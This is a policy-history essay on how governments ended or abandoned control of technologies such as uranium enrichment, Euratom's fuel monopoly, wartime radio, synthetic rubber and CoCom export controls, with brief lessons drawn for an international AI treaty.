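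USEC probably stopped enriching mainly because its plants were old. No owner could have run them profitably for long in competition with centrifuges, and the fall in prices after Fukushima would have hurt a public owner too. Private ownership better explains why nothing replaced them. A government that wants the capacity can build a plant even if it loses money, whereas USEC needed a return that would satisfy investors. It is uncertain whether a government-owned USEC would have built a new plant, given the government's record as owner before 1998.

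The trouble over the Russian purchase had a different cause, and it began while USEC was still government-owned. The government had given a security task to an organization that profited from doing it slowly. Falkenrath blamed the officials who made that choice rather than USEC, which was acting as any business would. In 1996 he recommended that the government keep ownership of USEC so that it could order the corporation to accept lower profits, but he said this would work only if the government supervised USEC much more closely than it had so far.

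## Euratom's supply monopoly: wide powers, narrow use

Unlike the US government, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) never sold its control of nuclear fuel. It still has the powers its six founding members gave it in 1957, but its Supply Agency hardly used them for about thirty years. In the 1990s the Agency began using them to limit imports.

### What the treaty gave the Community

Chapter 6 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the Agency a right of option, or first refusal, on the ores and nuclear fuels that members produce. Producers must offer them to the Agency before using, moving or storing them. The Agency also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. Power companies tell the Agency how much uranium they want, producers tell it what they can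 supply, and the Agency matches the two. If supply falls short, the Agency divides it in proportion to the orders. The European Commission, the Community's executive, supervises the Agency and can veto its decisions.

Under Chapter 8, the Community owns civil "special fissile materials", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. This ownership is largely formal, because whoever properly holds the material may use and consume it without limit, subject to health rules, the Agency's option and safeguards (inspections to check that nobody diverts it to another purpose).

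### Why France wanted a monopoly

France argued publicly that a monopoly would give every member equal access to fuel. It also said that the United States would refuse to cooperate, or would impose its own controls, unless Euratom controlled how members used the material. Deschamps argues in *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* that France mainly wanted to prevent West Germany from developing an independent nuclear industry, and to secure cheap fuel for its own, more advanced programme. France's request in December 1956 for ten years of preferential supplies supports this reading, because such treatment would have contradicted equal access.

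West German industry and the ministries for economic and nuclear affairs resisted the monopoly. A 2002 working paper for the European Parliament, *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty*, reports that Franz Josef Strauss, the country's first minister for nuclear affairs, rejected it as "socialistic". The American ambassador replied that the United States had the same kind of monopoly. The Germans also objected to unequal treatment, because France wanted military plants to be exempt from Euratom's controls, which would then bind only countries that had no plans to build a bomb.

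West Germany gave way on the military exemption in January 1957. In February the six governments agreed that the Community would own only the special fissile materials, although France had wanted it to own all nuclear material. France had also offered to let members buy abroad if Euratom's supplies were too small, too expensive, or on terms different from those of the world market. Two of these exceptions to the monopoly survive in Article 66 of the treaty. If the Agency cannot deliver in reasonable time, or can only do so at excessive prices, the Commission can let users contract directly with foreign suppliers for a year at a time.

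### How the monopoly fell out of use

The founders had feared a shortage of uranium, but by 1956 many already expected a surplus. In late 1957, before the treaty took effect, West Germany made its own agreements with the United States and Canada to obtain nuclear material. France and Italy made similar agreements with the United States. The European Parliament's paper concludes that the Agency had lost its core purpose by the time the members ratified the treaty. The Agency could still act as an intermediary for American fuel, but after a 1964 US law allowed private ownership of the fuel, European users no longer had to go through the Agency.

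The Agency started work on June 1, 1960, with rules that already set out a "simplified procedure". If the Commission found a clear surplus on the market, it could tell the Agency to let producers and users negotiate and sign contracts themselves. They then sent the contract to the Agency, and if it did not object within eight days, the contract counted as concluded by the Agency. This procedure did not apply to special fissile materials.

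The Euratom Supply Agency's own list of legal acts records these as rules of the Agency, approved by the Commission, so the member governments did not have to vote to loosen the monopoly. Amending Chapter 6 itself would have required a unanimous vote of those governments in the Council. The Parliament's paper instead attributes the rules to the Council.

The Agency tightened the procedure in 1975, when energy supplies looked less certain. Users could still negotiate directly, but each contract now needed the Agency's signature, and the Agency had ten working days to sign. This made the later refusals easier, since the Agency no longer had to object in time to stop a contract.

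The Parliament's paper describes what had become of the main powers by the start of this century:

| Power in the treaty | Use in practice |
|---|---|
| Exclusive right to conclude contracts | Users negotiated their own contracts and sent most of them to the Agency, except in France |
| Right of option | The Agency apparently never bought anything under it |
| Commercial and emergency stocks | The Agency and the Commission never built any |
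| Ownership of special fissile materials | The Agency never opened the financial account that the treaty required |
| The Agency's own capital | The Agency does not seem to have used any of it |

When a member of the European Parliament asked about the missing account, the Commission replied that its absence had caused no practical difficulties and that no government had asked for it. But in 1989 the Community's Court of Auditors called the Agency's position unsatisfactory and asked for agreement on the Agency's purpose.

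### Did an unused chapter still bind the members?

The treaty required the Council either to confirm Chapter 6 or to adopt new provisions after seven years, a period that ended on December 31, 1964. The Commission proposed a revision, but the Council neither confirmed the chapter nor replaced it, and the treaty had no rule for that case.

France maintained that the chapter had lapsed. It stopped sending the Commission annual reports on uranium prospecting and mining, and it bought and sold special fissile materials without telling the Agency. The Commission sued in 1971 (Case 7/71, *Commission v France*). France argued, among other things, that the Commission had known about its conduct since 1965 and could not complain six years later.

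The Court of Justice ruled against France. It reasoned that the members had created a community of unlimited duration and transferred real powers to it, so they could take those powers back only where the treaty expressly allowed. The supply rules remained binding even if a plentiful market made them less necessary. France could not rely on the legal uncertainty either, because the treaty gave it ways to resolve it. In 1978 the Court relied partly on the same chapter when it ruled that members could not join a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage unless the Community also took part.

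The Court therefore treated the missed deadline as a reason to continue the arrangement. Another court might have read the clause as a sunset clause and ended the arrangement. The members of Forethought's draft AI treaty could also miss their deadline for replacing its interim arrangement, so the draft would need to specify which rules apply if they do.

France still did not comply after the ruling. A 1993 Commission memo found that it was not submitting contracts between linked companies, and that practically all French nuclear companies were linked. COGEMA, the French fuel company, did not submit its purchases either. France also regarded enrichment as mere processing, and under Article 75 of the treaty the parties to a processing contract only have to notify the Agency.

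### Why nobody repealed it

The Commission tried to change the chapter in 1964, 1975, 1979 and 1982. Its 1982 proposal would have abolished both the right of option and the exclusive right to conclude contracts, and had the Agency observe and analyze the market instead. A report for a committee of the European Parliament objected that this would favor the countries with nuclear weapons and weaken solidarity among the members. The Commission submitted a revised version in 1984, but the Council never discussed it. The report's author wrote after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 that the public wanted stricter nuclear rules and that it was the wrong time to loosen them.

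The unanimity rule protected the chapter, since any government could block its repeal. France, which had ignored the chapter most openly, also opposed reopening the treaty. Disuse may have helped too, because governments had little reason to fight to repeal a monopoly that rarely prevented anyone from buying fuel. They might have tried harder if the Agency had insisted on buying the fuel itself.

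### Cheap Soviet uranium

The Soviet Union sold almost no natural uranium to the Community until 1989. Large quantities then reached the world market at very low prices. The Agency and the Commission feared that these sales would drive other producers out of business and leave Europe dependent on a few suppliers. The Agency therefore decided to refuse contracts that would take a power company's purchases from the former Soviet republics above 25 percent of its average needs for natural uranium, or 15 to 20 percent for enrichment.

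Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE), which ran a nuclear power station in Lower Saxony, tested the policy. In 1993 it signed a uranium contract with British Nuclear Fuels that did not specify the uranium's origin. When the Agency asked, the seller said it would probably be Russian. The Agency would not conclude the contract as signed, because the deal might make KLE too dependent on the former Soviet republics. KLE complained to the Commission that the Agency had failed to act within the time allowed. The Commission rejected the complaint, and KLE took the case to court.

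In 1997 the Court of First Instance found three legal obstacles to the contract, which went against the policy of diversifying supplies, was priced below even the spot market average, and would have given KLE an advantage over other users. The court accepted the 25 percent limit, which roughly matched the former Soviet republics' share of world production. The Court of Justice dismissed KLE's appeal in 1999. It considered only the diversification policy, which was enough to decide the case, and held that the Agency had discretion to bar imports that would make supplies less diverse.

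The courts left the Agency free to choose its policy. Empresa Nacional de Urânio, a small Portuguese producer, wanted the Agency to ensure that European users bought its more expensive uranium. The company lost in 1995 and again on appeal in 1997, because the treaty did not oblige the Agency to prefer European producers. The 1995 judgment also found the simplified procedure compatible with the treaty.

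Some members of the European Parliament called the import limits protectionist. Two of them, Jessica Larive and Madron Seligmann, wrote that Soviet-era mines really did produce uranium very cheaply and that Europe should take advantage of it. Britain and Sweden also disputed the policy. The critics had a fair point, since the treaty's drafters wanted to share out scarce uranium and the Agency was now turning away cheap uranium. But the treaty also required the Community to ensure regular supplies, and low prices at the time did not guarantee deliveries ten years later.

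The European Parliament's paper suggests that France became more cooperative with the Agency because both wanted to rely less on Russia. In June 2000 France and the Commission brought into force a confidential memorandum that set different procedures for different kinds of contract. The compromise required no treaty amendment and came 29 years after France had lost in court.

### The Agency and Russian fuel today

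New statutes in 2008 tasked the Agency with running a nuclear market observatory, according to World Nuclear News' *Euratom Supply Agency marks diamond anniversary* (2020). It publishes uranium price indices and looks for trends that could threaten supplies. Its work later expanded to radioactive materials for medicine, which come from a few ageing research reactors. The Agency thus acquired the observer's role that the Commission had proposed in 1982, while keeping its monopoly. In 2021 it replaced the 1960 rules, as amended in 1975, with new ones.

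Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Agency has again made reducing reliance on Russian fuel a priority. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says power companies have made significant progress. Russia delivered 2,185 tonnes of natural uranium to the EU in 2024, down from 3,419 in 2023, and its share of deliveries fell from about 23 percent to about 16 percent, according to *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*, a summary of that report. Russia remained the largest supplier of conversion, the step that turns uranium into a gas for enrichment, with about 22 percent.

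The fall did not continue in 2025. The Northern Miner's *Europe’s Russian uranium reliance grows, Sprott says* cites an investment firm's finding that Russian deliveries of uranium rose 7 percent, conversion 9 percent and enrichment 12 percent. The Agency's own figures for enrichment, as reported by S&P Global, look better or worse depending on the measure:

| Enrichment delivered to EU power companies | 2024 | 2025 |
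|---|---|---|
| From Russia, million SWU | 2.45 | 2.735 |
| Russian share | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| From the EU, million SWU | 6.654 | 8.844 |
| EU share | 64% | 72.9% |

Russia's share fell only because total deliveries grew faster than Russian ones. Some of the extra material may have gone into storage, since power companies were building up their stocks. A company that expects to lose a supplier might well buy more from it first, so the 2025 increase in Russian deliveries does not necessarily mean that long-term dependence is growing.

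These figures also don't show how much the Agency itself has achieved, because power companies had their own reasons to look for other suppliers. The Agency also has less authority over enrichment than over uranium. World Nuclear News explains that the Agency concludes contracts for nuclear material, but operators only notify it of enrichment, conversion and fuel fabrication services. This is close to the reading of the treaty that France defended for decades. For processing outside the EU, Article 75 lets the Commission block an arrangement only if the work would be inefficient or unsafe, or would lose material. Russia's share is therefore higher in the services, where the Agency has less power to refuse, than it was in natural uranium in 2024.

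The Euratom Supply Agency reports that its Advisory Committee, which links it with fuel producers and users, revived its working group on security of supply in June 2026. In its annual report for 2025, which followed, the Agency recommended ways for companies to keep their supplies secure. Besides signing supply contracts, the Agency can mostly only make recommendations.

The European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)* gives the Agency's staff as 17. That is enough people to read contracts and refuse some of them, which explains why the power to refuse was easy to keep and quick to revive. The Agency already received most of the contracts, so it knew who was buying what. Buying, storing and distributing fuel for a continent would take money, warehouses and experience that it has never had, and those powers still exist only on paper. An AI treaty body could likewise hold a right to refuse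 training runs, leave it unused for decades and still be able to revive it, if developers kept submitting their plans. If the body also had to inspect data centres or run the systems itself, it would need to keep trained staff and working equipment even in years when nobody thought they were necessary.

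## Controls removed after the emergency: radio, rubber and Cold War export controls

Euratom's members kept their supply monopoly in law long after the uranium shortage they feared had failed to appear. In three other cases, governments took control of a technology because of a specific danger and gave up that control once they thought the danger had passed. The US Navy took over American radio in 1917, the US government built a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War, and Western governments jointly restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949.

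### The Navy takes over radio

American Marconi, a subsidiary of British Marconi, was the dominant American radio company before the First World War. A 1912 law let the President take over or close private stations in wartime, but Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted permanent control. In December 1916, before the United States entered the war, he asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years and to license no new ones, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963).

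In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress* (1917), dated March 30, Daniels called private stations a "serious menace" to American neutrality. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), an unsent letter drafted the same day, he argued that radio was a natural monopoly because signals travel in all directions and interfere with one another, so only a single controller could make the system work. Officials also worried about Britain, which already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables. War would make the threat from private stations worse, but interference and British dominance would still be problems in peacetime.

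President Wilson used the 1912 law on April 6, 1917, the day the United States declared war. Under *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), the Navy took over the stations it needed and could close the rest. It acquired 59 commercial stations, more than the 55 it already ran. White notes in *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)* that private citizens could not legally keep even a working receiver. In July 1918 Congress authorized the President to take over telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems, but only for the duration of the war, according to the Telephone Museum's *On This Day in Telephone History July 16TH 1918*.

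The Navy also started buying stations, which it would still own when its wartime powers ended. It bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and American Marconi's coastal ones. The New York Herald (1918) reported that by December 1918 the Navy owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations.

### Congress refuses, and the Navy helps to found RCA

On December 12, 1918, a month after the armistice, Daniels asked a House committee to make the monopoly permanent. The purchases, which he presented as foresight, hurt his case. Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania complained that Daniels had bought radio equipment after the committee refused to approve it. American Marconi led the opposition, and the Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both houses of Congress. On January 16, 1919, the committee unanimously shelved the bill. Daniels tried again that July,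 but Congress did not act, and Wilson approved the return of the private stations to their owners on March 1, 1920.

The return was incomplete, because the Navy still owned most of the coastal stations. Congress let the Navy carry commercial messages for two years in places without adequate private service, then extended that permission twice and made it permanent in 1927.

The fear of British control also outlasted the war. In the spring of 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell British Marconi exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, then the best transmitter for long distances. Two naval officers, Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper, persuaded General Electric's directors to stop the talks. Bullard said privately that Wilson wanted an American company, but nobody looked into Wilson's role until 1929, when he and Bullard were both dead.

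General Electric now needed another customer for the alternator. It bought the British shares in American Marconi and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on October 17, 1919, to take over the business. Under RCA's articles of incorporation, all directors and officers had to be US citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of the stock. The company also invited a naval officer to present the government's views at board meetings.

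The Navy had wanted a closer arrangement, and its officers had drafted a charter under which it would urge Congress to grant RCA a monopoly of long-distance radio. In return, they expected RCA to license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers. Daniels would not sign without consulting Congress and his cabinet colleagues, so General Electric went ahead without him. RCA still got a virtual monopoly through its patents, but it had not agreed to license them freely.

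RCA then refused to sell vacuum tubes to rival ship-radio companies, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained to its chairman in December 1920, but RCA did not relax the policy until 1922, and then only with restrictions. Hooper had originally favored a private monopoly, but by the end of 1921 he was telling an American diplomat that monopoly was "a very bad thing", as Howeth records. The House of Representatives later ordered a Federal Trade Commission study of the industry.

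Howeth was a retired naval captain and probably sympathized with the Navy, though he relies heavily on letters written at the time. RCA described its own record more favorably, claiming in *A Quarter-Century of Radio Progress* (1944) that it had given the United States pre-eminence in international radio. Both this claim and Hooper's complaints could be true, since RCA could keep the British out and still treat its American customers badly.

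### Synthetic rubber: state ownership from the war to 1955

Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. The government paid for factories to make synthetic rubber and hired private companies, mainly oil and tire firms, to run them. The most important product was GR-S, a general-purpose rubber suitable for tires, made from butadiene and styrene.

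As early as 1946, officials drew up a plan to sell the plants. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, reports that officials wanted buyers for the main plants who would keep making rubber and form the core of a private industry. There were not enough such buyers. The government sold some of the less efficient plants, a plant that made the specialty rubber neoprene, and four of its five styrene plants.

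In the Rubber Act of 1948, the U.S. Congress aimed to secure enough capacity for a national emergency and to develop a competitive private industry. The Act temporarily barred the sale of the state-owned plants and let the government require manufacturers to use synthetic rubber in certain products. President Truman recalled in a message published by The American Presidency Project (1950) that state ownership was supposed to end whenever this was consistent with national security.

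Truman sent Congress a plan for the sale in January 1950, but the Korean War began that June. In a January 1952 message (Truman Library, 1952), he gave three reasons for avoiding any disruption: the fighting, a rubber stockpile still below its target, and plants already running at full capacity. Congress changed the expiry date of the 1948 Act in 1950, 1952 and 1953, the last time to May 1, 1955 (U.S. Code, 2011).

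### The conditions of the rubber sale

Congress passed the Rubber Producing Facilities Disposal Act on August 7, 1953. A special commission would negotiate the sales, and either house of Congress could block them within 60 days of receiving its report. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Disposal of Government-Owned Rubber-Producing Facilities* (2014), contains several protections for defence:

- Every sales contract had to include a national security clause. For ten years, the buyer had to keep the plant, or equivalent capacity, promptly available for making rubber.
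- The plants recommended for sale had to be able to produce at least 500,000 long tons of general-purpose rubber a year, and 43,000 of butyl, another synthetic rubber. (A long ton is 2,240 pounds.)
- The government had to keep unsold plants in working order on standby and could not sell them for three years after the main transfers.

The commission reported in January 1955, and the main sales went through that year. Congress passed separate laws in 1955 and 1956 to dispose of plants in Texas, West Virginia and Kentucky. After the commission closed, a government corporation administered the contracts, and the Secretary of Defense decided what the security clause required, under *Executive Order 10678* (1956). Congress dissolved the corporation in 1961, while the clauses were still in force, and gave its work to the agency that manages federal property.

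Solo thought the sale favored the companies that already ran the plants, because they had the trained staff and the research, and many also controlled either the raw materials or the market for the rubber. Truman's advisers had suggested limits on how much capacity one firm could buy, but Solo writes that the next administration ignored their antitrust proposals. The 1953 Act still required the commission to avoid giving anyone "unreasonable control" over production and to ask the Attorney General whether the sales would break antitrust law, but it set no fixed limit on a buyer's share.

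Solo also criticized the loss of the government's own expertise. An advisory commission of university scientists and industrial researchers recommended ending the government's rubber research programme, which cost about $1 million a year, and selling its laboratories in Akron, Ohio. Firestone, a tire company, bought the laboratories in 1957 for about $760,000, although they had cost more than $2 million to build. The advisers had a reasonable case, because three tire companies had by then each made a synthetic material much like natural rubber. Solo replied that a government needs its own scientists to judge what industry tells it. The security clause kept factories available for ten years but did not keep experts in government who could tell whether those factories were still adequate.

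### CoCom's veto

In CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, governments made decisions about exports jointly, while private companies continued to own the technology. The members agreed on lists of goods with military uses, including "dual-use" goods that also had civilian uses, and restricted their sale to communist countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* explains that CoCom was not based on a treaty and worked by consensus. Any member could therefore veto another's export of a controlled item, and the United States was the most likely to do so.

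The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. On November 16, 1993, CoCom's 17 members agreed to end it because its East-West focus no longer suited the risks they faced, according to its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. CoCom closed on March 31, 1994.

The members had hoped to have a successor ready by then. Talks had been going on for a year, but 28 countries did not agree until December 1995, in the Dutch town of Wassenaar. They adopted the founding document on July 12, 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997). No joint body operated for more than two years.

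Cupitt and Grillot, in *COCOM is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, point out that the members agreed to keep applying their existing export policies in the meantime. But each government now decided for itself which exports those policies allowed. The new arrangement made this national discretion permanent. RFE/RL's *Europe* (1996) reported that, unlike CoCom, the arrangement could not veto exports. By December 1996 it had 33 members, including Russia and most of the other former Warsaw Pact states.

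### What the loss of the veto changed

Some American critics had wanted to keep CoCom. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2000) accused the Clinton administration of abolishing a "relatively effective" system and weakening export controls at home. The trade magazine American Machinist took a different view. Its article *Wassenaar Failure* credits CoCom with some part in winning the Cold War but sees little use for its successor.

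Scholars have put more weight on what survived. Cupitt and Grillot treat the transition as a mixture of persistence and change, as their title suggests. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) describes CoCom as the template for the later export control regimes, which cover nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology as well as conventional arms. Neither point shows how many sensitive goods the veto would have stopped, because two governments can use the same list and still reach opposite decisions about the same machine.

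The members also gave Russia a say over future controls. Wassenaar changes its lists by consensus, so any member can block the addition of a new technology. Under CoCom, by contrast, the need for consensus had made it easier to stop an export.

Smaller groups of states have since imposed tighter controls without waiting for all Wassenaar members to agree. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others restricted technology exports to Russia, a fellow member. That October, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced computer chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands, where other leading makers of that equipment are based, adopted their own controls in 2023. The United States had to persuade both governments to act, whereas under CoCom it could have vetoed exports of listed equipment to the countries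 the committee covered.

### Comparing the three decisions

| | Radio | Synthetic rubber | CoCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the original emergency | Armistice, November 1918 | Japan's surrender, 1945 | Soviet collapse, December 1991 |
| Time from then until the control ended | Under 16 months | Nearly 10 years | 27 months |
| Main supporters of keeping it | Daniels and some naval officers | Truman, until the supply was secure | Some American security conservatives |
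| What replaced it | Private companies, led by RCA | Private companies with a ten-year duty to keep capacity | National decisions, then Wassenaar |

The rubber programme gives some support to the common claim that emergency powers tend to persist, though it lasted partly because few companies wanted the plants and partly because another war began before the government could sell them. The other two controls were easier to end. Congress had tied wartime control of communications to the war itself, and the station owners wanted their property back. CoCom's members had no treaty to amend, so their officials could close it at a meeting.

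An armistice or the dissolution of a state is also easy to observe, while the end of a danger from AI might not be. But the armistice ended only the wartime threat from private radio stations, not interference or British competition. The Soviet collapse removed CoCom's main target but was weak evidence about how Russia or China would behave thirty years later. The rubber decision rested on better evidence because it did not require anyone to predict peace. Officials could measure the stockpile and the capacity of the plants, and Congress sold the plants on the assumption that the country might need them again.

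The decision to return radio to private owners turned out fairly well. Interference became a serious problem as broadcasting spread in the 1920s, but Congress dealt with it by regulating private stations, an approach Daniels had thought inadequate. During the Second World War, a congressional committee proposed new wartime powers, which Congress could end early, over telephone and telegraph lines and cables. The government could rebuild its authority because the stations and wires were still on American soil. The private monopoly that followed the Navy's did real harm, though more to customers than to national security.

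The United States did not lose its supply of natural rubber again during the ten years the security clause was in force, so the sale was never tested in the emergency Congress had prepared for. Private industry did keep making synthetic rubber, which was Congress's main aim.

It is harder to judge whether closing CoCom was a mistake. Controls returned in 2022, but if CoCom had survived, its members might have disagreed about China and stopped respecting one another's vetoes. There is a stronger case against how they closed it, because they set an end date before agreeing on a successor. Once the veto had lapsed, any government that wanted it back needed the consent of countries that were now free to export as they chose.

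## Comparing the cases: common causes and arrangements that lasted

CoCom is the last of eight cases in which governments sold, ended or stopped using their control of a technology. Each period in the table runs from the treaty, law or takeover that established control to the year that control ended or passed to a company. Euratom's powers have no end date because they are still in the treaty.

| Case | Years of pooled or state control | Form of unwinding | Who started it | Duty or power that survived | Did control return? |
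|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 1964–2001 (37) | Sale with residual oversight | The United States, by allowing rivals in 1984 | Global coverage, service to dependent countries | No |
| Inmarsat | 1976–1999 (23) | Sale with residual oversight | Its Director General, in 1989 | Distress and safety service | No |
| Landsat | 1972–1985 (13) | Transfer to a company, then return | The Carter administration, in 1979 | Sale of images to everyone on equal terms | Yes, by a law of 1992 |
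| US enrichment | 1946–1998 (52) | Sale of the operating company | President Nixon, in 1969 | Purchase of Russian weapons uranium | In part, through subsidies and plans for defence plants |
| Euratom | 1957 to the present (69 on paper) | Disuse | Members, by buying fuel abroad from 1957 | Right to refuse contracts | In part, since the early 1990s |
| US radio | 1917–1920 (3) | Return to private owners | Congress, in 1919 | American control of RCA | No, but Congress later regulated stations |
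| Synthetic rubber | 1942–1955 (13) | Sale of the whole | Federal officials, in 1946 | Ten-year duty to keep capacity | No |
| CoCom | 1949–1994 (45) | Dissolution | Its 17 members, in 1993 | Shared control lists | In part, through smaller coalitions since 2022 |

The median period, excluding Euratom, is 23 years. Only Landsat went back to full government operation. Where governments resumed part of their role, they mostly did so without owning the technology. They now pay companies to build enrichment plants, refuse some fuel contracts, and restrict exports together with a few allies.

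### Seven possible causes

Seven explanations recur in accounts of these cases. A cause counts as present if it probably helped to end the control, absent if there is no good evidence that it did, and disputed if the evidence is mixed. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Possible cause | Present | Absent | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable rivals | Intelsat, Inmarsat, enrichment, Euratom | Landsat, radio, CoCom | Rubber |
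| Loss of the founding geopolitical motive | Radio, rubber, CoCom | Inmarsat, Landsat | Intelsat, enrichment, Euratom |
| Free-market policy | Intelsat, Inmarsat, Landsat, enrichment, radio, rubber | CoCom | Euratom |
| Sale revenue | Enrichment | Intelsat, Inmarsat, Euratom, radio, rubber, CoCom | Landsat |
| Slow decisions | Intelsat, Inmarsat | Landsat, Euratom, radio, rubber, CoCom | Enrichment |
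| Obsolete equipment | Enrichment | Inmarsat, Landsat, Euratom, radio, rubber, CoCom | Intelsat |
| A dominant member changing its mind | Intelsat | Does not apply to the four US programmes | Inmarsat, Euratom, CoCom |

The entries for rivals depend on when each rival appeared. France launched its SPOT satellite two years after Congress decided to commercialize Landsat, so SPOT helps explain why the government took Landsat back but not the earlier decision. Iridium and Globalstar had only announced their plans when Inmarsat's members began to look for a new structure, so a rival can have an effect before it starts operating.

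Forethought attributes Intelsat's end partly to the fading of Cold War motives. The thaw may have made the later steps easier, but President Reagan ended Intelsat's monopoly in 1984, five years before the Berlin Wall fell. In US enrichment, the end of the Cold War probably removed an objection to a plan that already existed, since Nixon and Ford had both wanted private enrichment at the height of the Cold War. The timing suggests some link. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and for all purposes in 1992, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), and Congress created USEC in 1992 too.

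Free-market policy is the most common cause, present in six of the eight cases. It influenced Congress in 1919 and 1953, before it became fashionable in the 1980s. Euratom is a disputed case because West German ministers objected to the monopoly as "socialistic" before it existed, but their principles are hard to separate from their wish to buy cheap fuel abroad.

USEC is the only case in which revenue clearly mattered. The Reagan administration wanted to stop spending money on Landsat and was willing to pay a subsidy to do so. The U.S. Congress' *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984* (1984) allowed the Secretary of Commerce to sign a contract for marketing the images only after determining that it would probably save the government money overall.

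Slow decision-making weakened Intelsat and Inmarsat, although the managers who complained most about it also wanted to run companies. In Euratom, by contrast, the need for unanimity kept the supply chapter in the treaty after most members had lost interest in it.

The last cause applies only to pooled control, since a single government has no other members to defy. Intelsat is the clear example. Euratom is less clear, because although France pressed for its monopoly and later ignored it, West Germany was making its own fuel agreements before the treaty took effect.

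### The trouble with studying only endings

All eight cases ended or fell into disuse. A cause common among them may be just as common among arrangements that survived, in which case it would not explain why these eight did not last. Social scientists call this "selection on the outcome".

A made-up example shows why studying only the arrangements that ended can be misleading. Suppose governments ran 100 arrangements like these and eight ended, six of them under governments that favored private ownership. If 75 of the 100 had such governments, 6 of 75 ended in that group and 2 of 25 in the other. Both rates are 8 percent, so the policy made no difference. If only 30 of the 100 had such governments, the rates would be 20 percent and about 3 percent, and the policy would look very important. Someone who studied only the eight endings could not tell these two cases apart.

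The same selection distorts the durations. The median of 23 years leaves out every arrangement still running, including some that are already much older.

A few arrangements that lasted help with part of this problem, because they can show that control continued even when a supposed cause of its undoing was present. They are not a random sample, so they cannot supply the missing rates.

### The weather satellites that Congress would not sell

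The closest comparison comes from the Landsat sale itself. The Reagan administration first proposed selling Landsat together with the weather satellites, which NOAA also ran. GAO's *Effects On Users Of Commercializing Landsat And The Weather Satellites* (1984) explains that the administration combined them because Landsat could not cover its costs, and the weather satellites would give the buyer a reliable income while the market for land images grew.

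GAO asked users about the plan, including officials from 18 federal agencies that used Landsat and seven that used the weather satellites. Most U.S. users of each system thought a private operator could harm them, though a few expected better service. Users of both systems feared higher prices and poorer data, and companies that processed the data feared the operator would drive them out of business.

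Congress nevertheless treated the weather satellites differently from Landsat. It barred the sale of the weather satellites in November 1983, and the Department of Commerce then invited bids for Landsat alone. In the 1984 Act, Congress said that the government should keep functions "essentially of a public service nature". Title VII of the Act forbade the President and all other officials to sell, lease or dismantle any part of the weather satellite systems. Even if circumstances changed and a sale seemed to be in the national interest, they could not proceed until Congress repealed the ban.

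This rule is still in the U.S. Code, under *Future considerations*. The government still runs weather satellites under a programme that Congress first authorized in 1961. Both systems were under the same president and agency and were part of the same sale proposal, so free-market policy and the wish to save money cannot explain why their outcomes differed.

Landsat and the weather satellites differed in who used them and how. Landsat already had paying customers, though its sales of about $7 million in fiscal year 1983 covered less than a third of the $22 million it cost to operate for nine months of that year. Weather data was mostly free or cheap for users, and the United States shared it with other countries through a United Nations exchange. Forecasters also need new data every day. Broad public dependence therefore probably protected the weather satellites and also led to the ban on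 selling them. The ban itself probably added some protection, since a sale would now need a vote in Congress rather than a quiet decision by officials, but Congress can repeal it with an ordinary law.

A ban on selling satellites also doesn't require anyone to build new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *NOAA's Geostationary Extended Observations (GeoXO) Satellite Program and Issues for Congress* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration cut the next generation from six satellites to four and dropped three of its five planned instruments. The expected cost fell from $19.6 billion to $11.9 billion. The administration also considered buying lightning data from companies instead of flying its own sensor. Congress responded by requiring an imager and a sounder, the two main weather instruments, on every satellite. The first should launch in 2032, about when the current satellites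 reach the end of their service, so a long delay could leave a gap in coverage.

Some conservatives want to go further and commercialize the forecasts that NOAA makes from the data. The policy blueprint Project 2025 called for the National Weather Service to "fully commercialize its forecasting operations", as quoted in *Here's what it would take to privatize the National Weather Service* (Jacobo, 2025). Donald Trump disavowed the blueprint during his campaign. A government could commercialize forecasting and still own every satellite.

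### Urenco and the sale that needed everyone's consent

Urenco is a useful comparison with USEC because it sells the same service. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to pool their centrifuge work, and Urenco was founded the next year. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE own the rest. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises safeguards, security, technology exports and changes of ownership. Urenco's *Governance* notes that the committee has no part in daily operations.

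Britain tried for years to sell its stake in Urenco. In 2005 the Dutch and German governments were blocking a plan to float the company for £1.7 billion, according to press reports collected in the WISE Uranium Project's *URENCO Company Links*. World Nuclear News' *UK decides on Urenco sale* reports that in 2009, as public finances worsened, Prime Minister Gordon Brown put Urenco on a £16 billion list of assets for sale. In April 2013 the UK government announced in *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer* that it would go ahead, on the grounds that the state should sell assets "where ownership itself does not deliver any policy objective".

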